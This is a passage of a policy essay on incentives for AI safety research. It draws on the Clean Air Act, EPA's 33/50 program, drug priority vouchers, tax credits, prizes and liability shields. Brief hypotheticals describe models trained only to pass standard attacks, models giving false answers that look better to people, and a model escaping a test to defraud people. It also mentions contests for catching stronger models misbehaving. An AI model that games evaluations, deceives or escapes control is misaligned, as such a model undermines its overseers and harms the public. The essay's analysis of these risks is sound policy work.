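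Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the ban on sharing created an "information vacuum" just as EPA needed to know what carmakers could do. EPA had to find out for itself, through technical assessments and a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975.

AI regulators could face both problems. If the law requires developers to use the best safeguards available, a developer that invents a costly but effective safeguard may have to adopt it, so it has less reason to look for one. Sharing safety methods would reduce duplicated work, but developers who meet to share them could also agree on what to tell the government is impossible. A regulator could let developers exchange finished research but forbid agreements about which safeguards to adopt or what to say about feasibility. Like California's independent suppliers, outside researchers would be valuable because they gain nothing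 by hiding a method that works.

### The 90 percent cut

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by 1976. Carmakers couldn't legally sell cars that missed the standards and faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each one. Equitable Growth (2016), in a case study of the industry, calls the act probably the most famous "technology-forcing" law in American history, meaning a law that demands results no existing technology can achieve.

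Congress also let EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. In 1972 EPA refused the carmakers' request for a suspension, but a federal court sent the decision back the next year because EPA hadn't adequately supported its prediction that the technology would be ready. So although Congress had set a firm deadline, EPA still carried much of the burden of proving that carmakers could meet it. EPA then granted the extra year, and EPA and Congress delayed the standards several more times during the 1970s.

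| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90% cut | Model year when the standard took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1994, after Congress relaxed it in 1977 |

The law was stronger than the delays suggest. When EPA granted the first suspension, it set temporary limits for 1975 strict enough to require new equipment on many cars, with stricter limits in California. Most new American cars that year had a catalytic converter, in which metals such as platinum turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. A more advanced version, which also removes nitrogen oxides, became common around 1981.

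Leaded gasoline ruins converters, so carmakers also depended on filling stations to sell unleaded fuel, which they couldn't make them do. EPA solved this with rules in 1974 that required unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phasedown of lead in gasoline from these rules. An AI safeguard might similarly depend on other companies, such as cloud providers or chip makers, and then a mandate on developers alone wouldn't be enough.

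New cars are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026), although part of that improvement came from decades of later rules. Drivers gained almost nothing from catalytic converters, so carmakers would have had little reason to install them without a mandate. The mandate was therefore probably responsible for nearly all of the installations, even though the full standards took effect years late.

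In a 2005 study of the episode, David Gerard and Lester Lave concluded that carmakers' research effort depended on competition and on whether they believed EPA would enforce the law. As everyone knew, EPA could hardly have stopped General Motors from selling cars nationwide. Stricter limits in California were a more believable threat, because a carmaker could lose sales there without the whole industry shutting down. Competition helped because one company's success undermined the others' claims that the standards were impossible to meet. Honda, then a small seller in the United States, demonstrated an engine that could meet the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

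This history contradicts part of the earlier prediction that rewards work better than mandates when officials want an answer but can't say how to find it. Congress didn't know how to build a clean car, but EPA could measure a car's emissions. A mandate can force invention if officials can measure success and companies believe they will be penalized for failing.

Some AI safety goals might fit that description, such as reducing how often a model gives dangerous help under a standard set of attacks, though developers might then train their models specifically for those attacks. Nobody has a measure like grams per mile for the risk that a highly capable model will fail to pursue its developers' goals in situations they never tested, so ordering a 90 percent reduction in that risk would mean little until someone developed one.

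### Did the 33/50 volunteers pollute less?

Other environmental programs used rewards, including a prize for an efficient refrigerator and government purchasing of energy-saving equipment, which later sections cover. EPA's 33/50 program of 1991 offered participating companies little more than certificates and good publicity. Its goal was to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies didn't have to set their own targets, and they faced no penalty for dropping out.

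About 1,300 companies joined, and EPA announced that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. But EPA measured the reduction from 1988, three years before the program existed, and included cuts by companies that never joined. Joining also required almost nothing of companies that already planned to pollute less, so a simple comparison of members with nonmembers would credit the program with cuts those companies would have made anyway.

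Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, tried to deal with this selection problem. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the program. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments to it. After accounting for differences between the plants, they found no link between a plant's commitment and lower releases of the 17 chemicals.

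Their comparison could miss a real effect if a company joined and then cut pollution at all its plants, because plants with and without their own commitments would show similar reductions. Vidovic and Khanna chose this design to exclude the publicity that parent companies gained from joining, so their result is stronger evidence that a plant's pledge adds nothing by itself than that the whole program failed.

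Researchers also disagree about the effect of the program as a whole. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (a different Khanna) found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants than at others. Their comparison also includes plants whose parent companies never joined, so it can detect companywide improvements, but it is more exposed to the selection problem. Gamper-Rabindran's plant-level study reached a similar conclusion to Vidovic and Khanna's, and studies that compare whole companies have had mixed results. The program seems very unlikely to have had an effect anywhere near the advertised 50 percent.

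All these researchers could at least check the pledges, because a separate law required plants to report their toxic releases every year. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research could not be checked this way. A government that wants to rely on voluntary AI commitments could start by making developers report the figures needed to verify them.

The program may also have included a hidden reward. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators gave participants less scrutiny, that companies joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell as a result. If so, 33/50 didn't test goodwill alone. Lighter oversight costs a government no money, but giving it to AI developers just for signing a pledge would be dangerous, because the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to sign.

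## Do prizes, vouchers and tax credits produce additional research?

Prizes, vouchers and tax credits are worth money, unlike the 33/50 program's certificates, so they should attract more effort. It is harder to tell how much of the research they fund would have happened anyway.

| Tool | Who specifies the work | Who bears the risk of failure | When the reward arrives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
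| Prize | The sponsor states the result it wants | The entrants | After someone succeeds | The sponsor |
| US priority review voucher | The government lists the diseases, and companies choose the drugs | The company | When the FDA approves the drug | The company that buys the voucher, plus FDA staff time |
| EU antibiotic voucher | The EU decides which antibiotics qualify | The company | After the antibiotic qualifies | Patients and health systems, which wait a year longer for cheap copies of some medicine |
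| Tax credit | The law defines which spending counts, and companies choose the projects | The company and taxpayers | When the company files its taxes, even if the research failed | Taxpayers |

### A faster review to use or sell

Congress created the priority review voucher in 2007 to encourage drugs for tropical diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to pay for new medicines. Congress added rare children's diseases in 2012 and treatments for biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug gets a voucher for a faster review of another drug, according to GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020). The FDA aims to finish that review in 6 months instead of the usual 10. The standard of evidence stays the same, and the FDA can still reject the drug.

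The company can use the voucher or sell it. If a drug earns $600 million a year in profit, four more months on the market before its patent expires could be worth about $200 million.

Resale prices have varied a lot. Companies had sold 17 of the first 31 vouchers by September 2019, for between about $67 million and $350 million. Ridley's *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017) put the average of the first four sales at $200 million, but by mid-2018 the latest published price was $110 million. Prices have since recovered. In November 2026 the German company BioNTech agreed to pay $205 million for a voucher, according to trend.at's *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV* (2026). Egetis Therapeutics, which received a voucher that September, agreed to sell it for $190 million. About half the net proceeds will go to the former owners of another company.

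### Did vouchers change what companies developed?

GAO found three studies that drew conclusions about this, one for each program:

- **Tropical diseases.** Jain, Hwang and colleagues (2017) found no increase in new drugs entering clinical trials. Tropical drugs' share of all drugs in development fell slightly.
- **Rare children's diseases.** Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) also found no increase in new drugs starting trials. But drugs that could earn a voucher became more likely to move from the first phase of trials to the second than drugs for rare adult diseases, which could not.
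- **Biological and other threats.** Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2018) found that 25 of the 26 treatments in trials already had public support, so a voucher would often be a second subsidy for the same work.

Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), three FDA employees, reached a more favorable conclusion about vouchers for tropical diseases in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. They included laboratory-stage projects, which Jain and colleagues had left out. For diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, companies started an average of 21 projects a year before the program and 53 a year afterward. For rarer tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12.

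Research on infectious diseases in general also grew around 2007, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the program. Kerr and colleagues compared the two trends and still found a positive effect, mainly for the rarer tropical diseases, but they say they aren't fully confident in their statistical model. They also point out that project starts jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, after several had sold for high prices. Starts also jumped in 2013, for no reason connected with vouchers. Of the 523 projects begun under the program, 85 percent had either failed or not yet reached human trials.

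The timing of the reward could explain why vouchers seem to help existing drugs more than they lead to new ones. Suppose a voucher is worth $200 million and a company's cost of capital is 10 percent a year. For a new project with a one-in-ten chance of approval in ten years, the voucher is worth about $8 million today. For a drug with an even chance of approval in two years, it is worth about $83 million.

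All seven companies that GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal, and all seven had an interest in keeping the program. A small nonprofit developer gave a more convincing account, because it relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available. Other people GAO interviewed said companies had often collected vouchers for drugs they would have developed anyway or had already sold abroad.

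Vouchers don't need an annual vote on spending, but they take up regulators' time. RAPS's *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers* reported that in 2016 the FDA wanted Congress to end the children's program. The agency complained that it had to rush reviews of drugs it didn't consider urgent. The companies that used the first 16 vouchers paid almost $44 million in extra fees, but the FDA couldn't say whether this covered the cost, and finding reviewers with the right expertise takes time even when there is money to pay them.

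An AI voucher would have the same problem. More basically, a right to faster review has value only where the government already delays releases. If it does, a developer could earn a voucher with good safety research and sell it to a less careful rival, whose model officials would then have to review in a hurry.

### The program that keeps expiring

Congress has never made the children's voucher program permanent. Of the 569 drug registrations the FDA granted in the program's first ten years, 241 came in 2020, when companies expected a registration deadline (Mease, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of the first ten years of FDA's rare pediatric disease*). The rush shows that companies wanted the vouchers, but it is poor evidence of extra research because a company could register a drug based on animal studies or even published case reports.

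The FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program lapsed on December 20, 2024. Congress's renewal, which became law on February 3, 2026, extends it to September 2029. By then the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for drugs against 47 rare children's diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The lapse is unlikely to show much about whether vouchers produce additional research, because drug projects take far longer than 14 months and companies had reason to expect a renewal.

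The new law also requires GAO to study whether the vouchers work. Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026) puts the deadline five years after enactment, in February 2031. Congress will therefore have to decide on the next renewal before the study is due.

An agency can end its own programs even more easily. Liu reported in November that the FDA had shelved a separate pilot, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, after the commissioner who launched it left (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). A developer considering a three-year safety project would discount any reward that might disappear before the project finished.

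### Europe's voucher for antibiotics

Doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly, so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. This is good for public health, but it leaves the company that developed the drug with few sales.

The EU offers developers of priority antibiotics a voucher for one more year of data protection, during which makers of generics can't rely on the original company's trial results. A developer can use the voucher once, on the antibiotic or on another drug, including another company's (PharmTech, 2025), so it can sell the extra year to whoever values it most. To limit the cost to national health budgets, the law excludes medicines with annual sales above €490 million in the preceding four years (Council of the EU, 2025).

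This is a more expensive way to raise money than the American voucher. The buyer has no reason to pay the antibiotic developer as much as the extra year is worth, so health systems may spend more on brand-name medicine than the developer receives, and the buyer keeps the difference. With the American voucher, the buyer profits mostly from selling a new drug earlier.

The European Parliament gave the law final approval on November 25, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). Taylor Wessing expects the regulation to apply from 2028, two years after its publication (*The 2026 Pharma Package*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet on whether the voucher leads to more antibiotics.

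### What did the Orphan Drug Act's tax credit do?

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 supports drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It originally gave companies a tax credit for half of what they spent on clinical trials, and Congress cut this to a quarter starting in 2018. The law also provides research grants and seven years in which the FDA won't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease.

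Companies brought only about ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Rodriguez-Monguio, Spargo and Seoane-Vazquez (2017), in *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs*, counted 554 orphan drug approvals from 1983 to 2015, covering 277 diseases. Arbel, a law professor who wants a similar tax credit for AI safety, describes the results as a new category of medicine that the market had abandoned.

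It is hard to tell how much of this came from the credit, because the exclusivity began at the same time. Exclusivity seems to have been a modest benefit for most drugs, since many already had patents that lasted as long. Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues cite an estimate that it added an average of 0.8 years of protection, though seven years would matter a great deal for a drug with no patent. Advances in genetics and insurers' willingness to pay very high prices also made rare diseases more attractive to drug companies.

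The best evidence I know of is a 2008 paper by the economist Wesley Yin, who tracked new clinical trials for rare diseases before and after the Orphan Drug Act. Trials increased, and the increase lasted for the more common of these diseases but was temporary for the rarest. A tax credit lowers the cost of research, but a company still needs enough customers to recover the rest. Yin couldn't fully separate the effect of the credit from that of the market exclusivity the law also granted.

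A 2015 report for the biotechnology industry's trade group and a patients' organization estimated that companies would have developed a third fewer orphan drugs without the tax credit. Even if this estimate from an interested party is right, taxpayers also subsidized the roughly two-thirds of drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

Critics accuse companies of dividing common diseases into smaller ones to qualify for orphan drug incentives. For example, a company might seek approval for one genetic type of lung cancer, then another. By 2015, 53 brands had between two and six orphan approvals each. This doesn't prove abuse, since one drug can treat several distinct rare diseases. But Yin found in a later paper that a substantial part of the extra research went to subdivisions of common diseases. Some of that research may have been valuable, because a drug can work in one genetic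 group and not in others. The FDA also requires a medical reason for the division.

The comparison with AI safety has an important weakness, because a successful orphan drug is a product that can often be sold at a high price, while a study of whether a model could help build a virus gives the developer nothing to sell.

### A 25 percent credit for AI safety

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a credit for a quarter of what a frontier developer spends on safety and related research. The memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, sets four main conditions:

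- The developer must spend more on this research than it did the year before.
- It must publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them.
- It must maintain a public policy on how it will assess and manage risks.
- The credit expires after ten years unless Congress renews it.

Congress left the idea out of its 2025 budget law, which the group had hoped would include it.

A credit at rate t covers t × c of a study's cost c, so the firm runs the study if its private benefit b is greater than (1 − t) × c. At 25 percent, the credit changes the decision only for studies that already return between 75 and 100 percent of their cost to the firm. In the earlier invented example, the Active Site biology trial returned about 66 percent. A 25 percent credit would be worth $475,000, less than the $650,000 gap between the trial's cost and its private benefit, so the developer still wouldn't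 run it. The original 50 percent orphan credit would have been large enough to cover the gap.

The proposed credit could be worth much less than its stated amount. In Haykel's example in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a developer spends $40 million and earns a benefit of $10 million, but he describes that benefit as tax-free income. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the developer would save $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. A developer that makes a loss would get nothing from either a tax credit or a tax exemption unless it could sell the credit or receive it in cash, which Haykel suggests allowing.

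The condition about last year's spending fails to stop the government from paying for existing work, because the credit applies to all of this year's spending once the developer passes the baseline. If Haykel's developer spent $39 million last year, it could earn $10 million for adding $1 million. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000. Safety budgets will often grow anyway in an industry expanding this fast, so many developers would qualify without changing their plans. A developer that ran an unusually large trial one year would have to exceed that year's spending to qualify the next, which is a reason to avoid large trials.

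Publication helps other developers learn from taxpayer-supported research. But as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, some developers might choose not to investigate if they had to publish their findings, and a credit this small may not persuade them to.

General research tax credits increase research. In a 2019 review, the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Heidi Williams concluded that cutting the after-tax cost of research by 10 percent eventually raises research spending by at least 10 percent. If safety research responded at the low end of that estimate, a developer planning to spend $100 million would spend $125 million under a 25 percent credit. The government would pay about $31 million for $25 million of extra research, and the additionality would be 20 percent ($25 million of the $125 million). The credit could still be worthwhile if the research were valuable enough to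 the public.

### Can a tax inspector recognize safety research?

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy safer AI. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which should reduce opposition from companies and politicians worried about China.

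The main objection is that safety work overlaps with work on capabilities (what a model can do). Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Arbel acknowledges that models often score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

In a 2025 draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki gives two replies to the concern that developers would divert a safety subsidy to capabilities work. First, outsiders would attest to the work and audit it. He would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as interpretability research (studying how a model works internally) and tests against deliberate attacks, and refine them later. He argues that waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities in the meantime. Second, he argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational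 for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal.

A developer can cheat more easily by relabeling its existing work as safety research than by diverting resources, and the second reply doesn't address this. If a developer relabeled $200 million of ordinary model training, a 25 percent credit would bring in $50 million without any additional research.

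Companies have relabeled other expenses as research to claim subsidies before. China gave tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabeled expenses made up 24.2 percent of the research spending those firms reported. The American proposal also has a threshold, which is the previous year's spending. One of its eight qualifying areas is "Human-AI Collaboration", which could cover much of the work of designing a chatbot.

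Mislabeling capabilities work as safety research could increase danger as well as waste money, because a credit that funded capabilities would resemble the general subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model. They found that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often increase the danger, although subsidizing a much more careful one often helps.

The objection is weaker for work that an inspector could easily verify, such as an outside trial like Active Site's. A credit limited to such trials would be hard to abuse. But a government could also require these trials more easily than other research. The case for a reward is strongest for open-ended research, which is the hardest kind for a tax inspector to recognize.

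### A prize for a better refrigerator

A prize avoids this problem by paying for a result. In the early 1990s, 24 American electric utilities offered about $30 million for a refrigerator that used at least 25 percent less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed and contained no chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They wanted this because saving electricity could cost them less than building power plants.

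Fourteen companies submitted bids, and Whirlpool won in 1993. The utilities paid out the money as each refrigerator reached a customer in their areas, so Whirlpool had to make a product that worked and that people would buy. Whirlpool sold fewer than the planned 250,000 or so, didn't collect the full amount, and later dropped the model.

The contest may still have helped bring about stricter regulation. In 2001, a new federal standard cut the electricity refrigerators could use by about 30 percent, close to what Whirlpool's design had achieved. The prize had given a refrigerator maker a reason to prove that a stricter standard was possible, whereas carmakers had a reason to hide their pollution controls. It is unclear how much the prize contributed, because manufacturers expected tighter standards anyway and already had to replace the chemicals.

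### Prizes for AI safety

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* (2026) that a prize works best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily check the solution. He is most optimistic about prizes for hardware that verifies how companies use AI chips. For example, a sponsor could offer a prize for a device that lets a data center run existing AI models but not train new ones, specifying its maximum cost and how well it must work. A rule or treaty limiting training would need something like this, and it would hardly matter who invented it.

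Delaney is pessimistic about writing a similar specification for alignment. A sponsor could offer billions to whoever solves it and let a diverse panel of researchers decide when someone has. But progress will probably come in many small steps by different people, and a single prize at the end would reward few of the contributors. It would also give researchers a reason to hide early results and failures from one another. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

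Research on controlling untrustworthy models falls in between. A contest could ask entrants to build a weak model that catches a stronger one misbehaving, within a fixed computing budget. Entries would be easy to score, but entrants might build a model that catches only the misbehavior in the contest.

AI safety contests have so far been small. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to get a model to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to people. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 that year for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers gave 11 entries the smallest prize, $5,000, and awarded none of the larger ones. Researchers at Google then found that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved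 again in a still larger model, which shows how quickly a carefully specified AI question can go out of date. Both contests collected many ideas for little money, but neither measured how much of the work people would have done without a prize.

Delaney also argues that a philanthropist whose investments are growing quickly should pay later through prizes rather than now through grants. A commenter under his post objects that entrants with equally good investments will discount a later payment just as much. The vouchers have the same weakness because they also pay late, and the delay is hardest on researchers who can't finance years of work themselves.

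### Would any of this move a frontier developer?

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month. Its next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. Delaying the model by a month would then cost the developer $250 million in profit.

| Reward | Amount | Length of delay it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
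| Haykel's example, as untaxed income | $2.1 million | 6 hours |
| Haykel's example, as a full credit | $10 million | 1 day |
| A prize the size of the refrigerator contest's | $30 million | 4 days |
| A payment equal to a drug voucher's recent price | $200 million | 24 days |
| A very large prize | $1 billion | 4 months |

Even the last row assumes the developer is certain to win. With a one-in-four chance, the $1 billion prize would pay for one month of delay. The table also leaves out the danger of falling behind, which counted for ten times as much as the ordinary cost of waiting in Gan's model of the AI race. If the same ratio held here, a month's delay would cost $2.75 billion in total, and a guaranteed $1 billion prize would pay for 11 days.

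When chips are scarce, a tax credit for research that needs a lot of computing power also has to be weighed against what customers would pay for those chips. Arbel is right that a credit doesn't have to match a company's whole budget, because it only has to change where the next team or cluster of chips goes. But it can be too small to do even that. Suppose a safety project uses chips that cost $10 million to run but could have earned $30 million from customers. A 25 percent credit on the recorded cost pays the developer $2.5 million, while the developer gives up $20 million in profit.

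Rewards can more easily influence whether developers run cheap studies. The $700,000 reward in the earlier example would cover the gap for a biology trial regardless of how rich the developer was. But its managers might not bother to pursue the reward, since the company in this example takes in that much about every six minutes.

The same amount of money matters much more to a university laboratory or a startup. Four of the companies GAO interviewed thought vouchers might matter more to small drug developers, and for the same reason Delaney suggests reserving some AI prizes for people outside the frontier companies. Outsiders could build verification devices or find flaws in models whose weights anyone can download, but they couldn't study an unreleased model unless its developer gave them access.

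## Can protection from lawsuits be exchanged for safety testing?

Most of the cash rewards in the previous section look small beside a frontier developer's revenue. Protection from lawsuits could be worth much more, because one catastrophe could lead to claims for billions of dollars. Injured people would bear the cost instead of the government, because they would give up some or all of their right to compensation.

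### How a lawsuit over AI harm would work

In the United States, claims for injury and property damage mostly fall under tort law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. To win a negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a company that releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, which he couldn't have done without it. A jury would ask whether a careful company would have tested more or added better safeguards. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so skipping a test that rivals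 run is risky.

The victims might still lose, or never sue. Someone whose bank login was stolen may not find out that the thief used AI. Courts also tend to excuse a company that couldn't have foreseen the misuse, although developers that publicly warn about misuse would find that hard to argue. Some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and states could differ over AI in the same way.

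Some courts might treat an AI system as a product, which could subject its developer to stricter liability. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the design of the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead on that basis.

### Four kinds of shield

A liability shield could change the worm case in four ways:

| Shield | Effect on the lawsuit | What the developer still risks |
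|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses it | Only cases under an exception, such as recklessness |
| Cap | The victims can win, but only up to a fixed sum | The fixed sum |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves it met a stated standard | Failing to prove it |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful unless the victims prove otherwise | Victims with strong evidence |

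A presumption that the developer took reasonable care adds little protection, because victims in a negligence suit already have to prove that the developer was careless. It matters mainly if the court requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it.

### What a shield takes away

Shielding a developer from lawsuits in exchange for one piece of safety work removes some of its reason to do the rest. The invented example from earlier sections shows how this can go wrong. The biology trial costs $1.9 million and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a $125 billion disaster. Suppose the total chance of that disaster is three in 10,000, and a $500,000 filter for dangerous requests would remove another one in 10,000. Without the shield, lawsuits would make the developer pay a tenth of the damage.

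The table shows the developer's safety spending plus its expected lawsuit costs, in millions of dollars. The developer gets protection from lawsuits only if it runs the safety trial.

| Developer's choice | No shield | Full immunity | Shield removing 55% of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Filter only | **3.00** | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Trial only | 4.40 | **1.90** | 3.03 |
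| Both | 3.65 | 2.40 | **2.96** |

Without a shield, the developer installs the filter and skips the trial. With full immunity, it runs the trial but drops the filter, so society spends $1.4 million more for the same reduction in risk. With the partial shield, the developer does both, but only because the shield removes between 52 and 60 percent of the liability, limits that no legislature could know in advance.

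The government could make the filter another condition of immunity. But it would then have to list every precaution worth taking, and a developer that had done everything on the list would gain nothing in court from doing more.

Protection from lawsuits is also worth little to a firm that doesn't expect to pay much anyway, such as one with too few assets to pay a judgment. If this developer expected to pay only a fiftieth of the damage, its total expected liability would be $750,000, and it wouldn't run the trial even in exchange for full immunity.

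### Vaccines: a shield with a compensation fund

The best-known American protection from lawsuits covers vaccine makers. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, families filed nine suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

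In 1986 Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose now pays for it. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless or, for certain listed injuries, that the vaccine was the cause. They can reject the fund's award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

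The vaccine program's fund seems to compensate people efficiently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about 85 percent of the money in the program and about half in ordinary tort cases, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

But Congress granted this protection to keep manufacturers in business, not in exchange for trials, which the FDA already required before approving a vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs. After gaining the protection, manufacturers did switch to a safer whooping cough vaccine, which the FDA approved for American infants in 1996, but Japan had used vaccines of that type since 1981.

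Most of the conditions that made this protection from lawsuits defensible don't hold for AI. AI developers don't have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe before release, no fund compensates people harmed by the models, and lawsuits haven't driven developers out of the market.

### Audits that companies keep secret

A company that looks for its own violations may produce evidence that a regulator or plaintiff uses against it. Oregon tried to remove this deterrent in 1993 by making companies' internal environmental audits privileged, which meant that opponents couldn't use them as evidence in court. More than 20 states passed laws to encourage such audits. Some created a similar privilege, and others waived penalties for violations that a company found, promptly reported and fixed. EPA opposed keeping audits secret, but from 1995 it reduced its own penalties for companies that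 reported their own violations.

The evidence that these laws led to more audits is weak. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant effect. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico reported in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under EPA's policy were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the law gave them immunity for doing so, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. So immunity seems to encourage self-reporting, but companies also need a reason to fear that someone else will find the violation.

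An audit privilege for AI would let a developer commission a trial like Active Site's without creating evidence that future plaintiffs could use. Developers would probably test more, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, but the privilege would hide the bad results that the public most needs to know about. Lower penalties for developers that promptly report what they find would preserve some of the incentive to test without keeping dangers secret.

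### An amnesty for overdue data

Many chemical companies had not told EPA about risks that the law required them to report, and in 1991 EPA offered them a deal. A company that searched its files and handed over the missing information would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects on people and $6,000 for most other studies, up to $1 million in total. The ordinary penalty could reach $25,000 a day for each violation.

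More than 100 companies joined and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. The $1 million cap probably encouraged the companies with the most to disclose, because at $6,000 per study, a company reached the cap after 167 studies and paid nothing for the rest.

The amnesty didn't uncover everything. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $10 million in penalties for withholding information, some of it dating from 1981, about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The amnesty rewarded companies for disclosing existing information, not for doing new research. It could work only because companies already had a duty to report and faced large fines for breaking it. An amnesty for AI developers might similarly bring out old test results they had kept private. Repeating it regularly would be a mistake, because developers would learn to wait for the next one.

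### A defense for companies with good cybersecurity

In 2018 Ohio gave companies an affirmative defense against negligence suits over data breaches. To use it, a company must have a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the standard changes, the company has a year to update its program. Other states have since passed weaker or narrower versions. Connecticut's 2021 law protects a company only from punitive damages, which a court may add to punish bad conduct.

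Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader shield in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum. Nobody seems to have measured whether the laws in other states improved security.

Ohio's cybersecurity law is still the closest precedent for AI testing, because it protects companies that meet an outside standard that experts keep revising. But cybersecurity had established standards before states wrote these laws, and AI safety has fewer. AI models also change quickly, so if companies had a year to meet each revised standard, a model might no longer be among the most capable by the deadline.

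### Ball's private certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, proposed that developers earn protection from some lawsuits through private certification. The government would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer would choose one of these bodies and submit to an audit each year. In return, people couldn't sue the developer under tort law for harm caused by customers who misuse its models.

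The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate. It also stays liable for harm that doesn't involve misuse by a customer. For example, victims could still sue if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's call. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards, and that plaintiffs would sue whichever company has the most money. A Chinese startup built the AI agent Manus partly on one of Anthropic's models. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

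The comparison with the phone company is weak for the most dangerous misuse. A model might give an amateur the expertise to build a virus, whereas a telephone doesn't teach a caller how to commit fraud. A phone company also can't stop a swindler's call without listening to everyone's, but AI developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The concern about inexperienced juries is stronger, though a shield is only one way to address it. A legislature could instead write standards for courts to consider without making them decisive.

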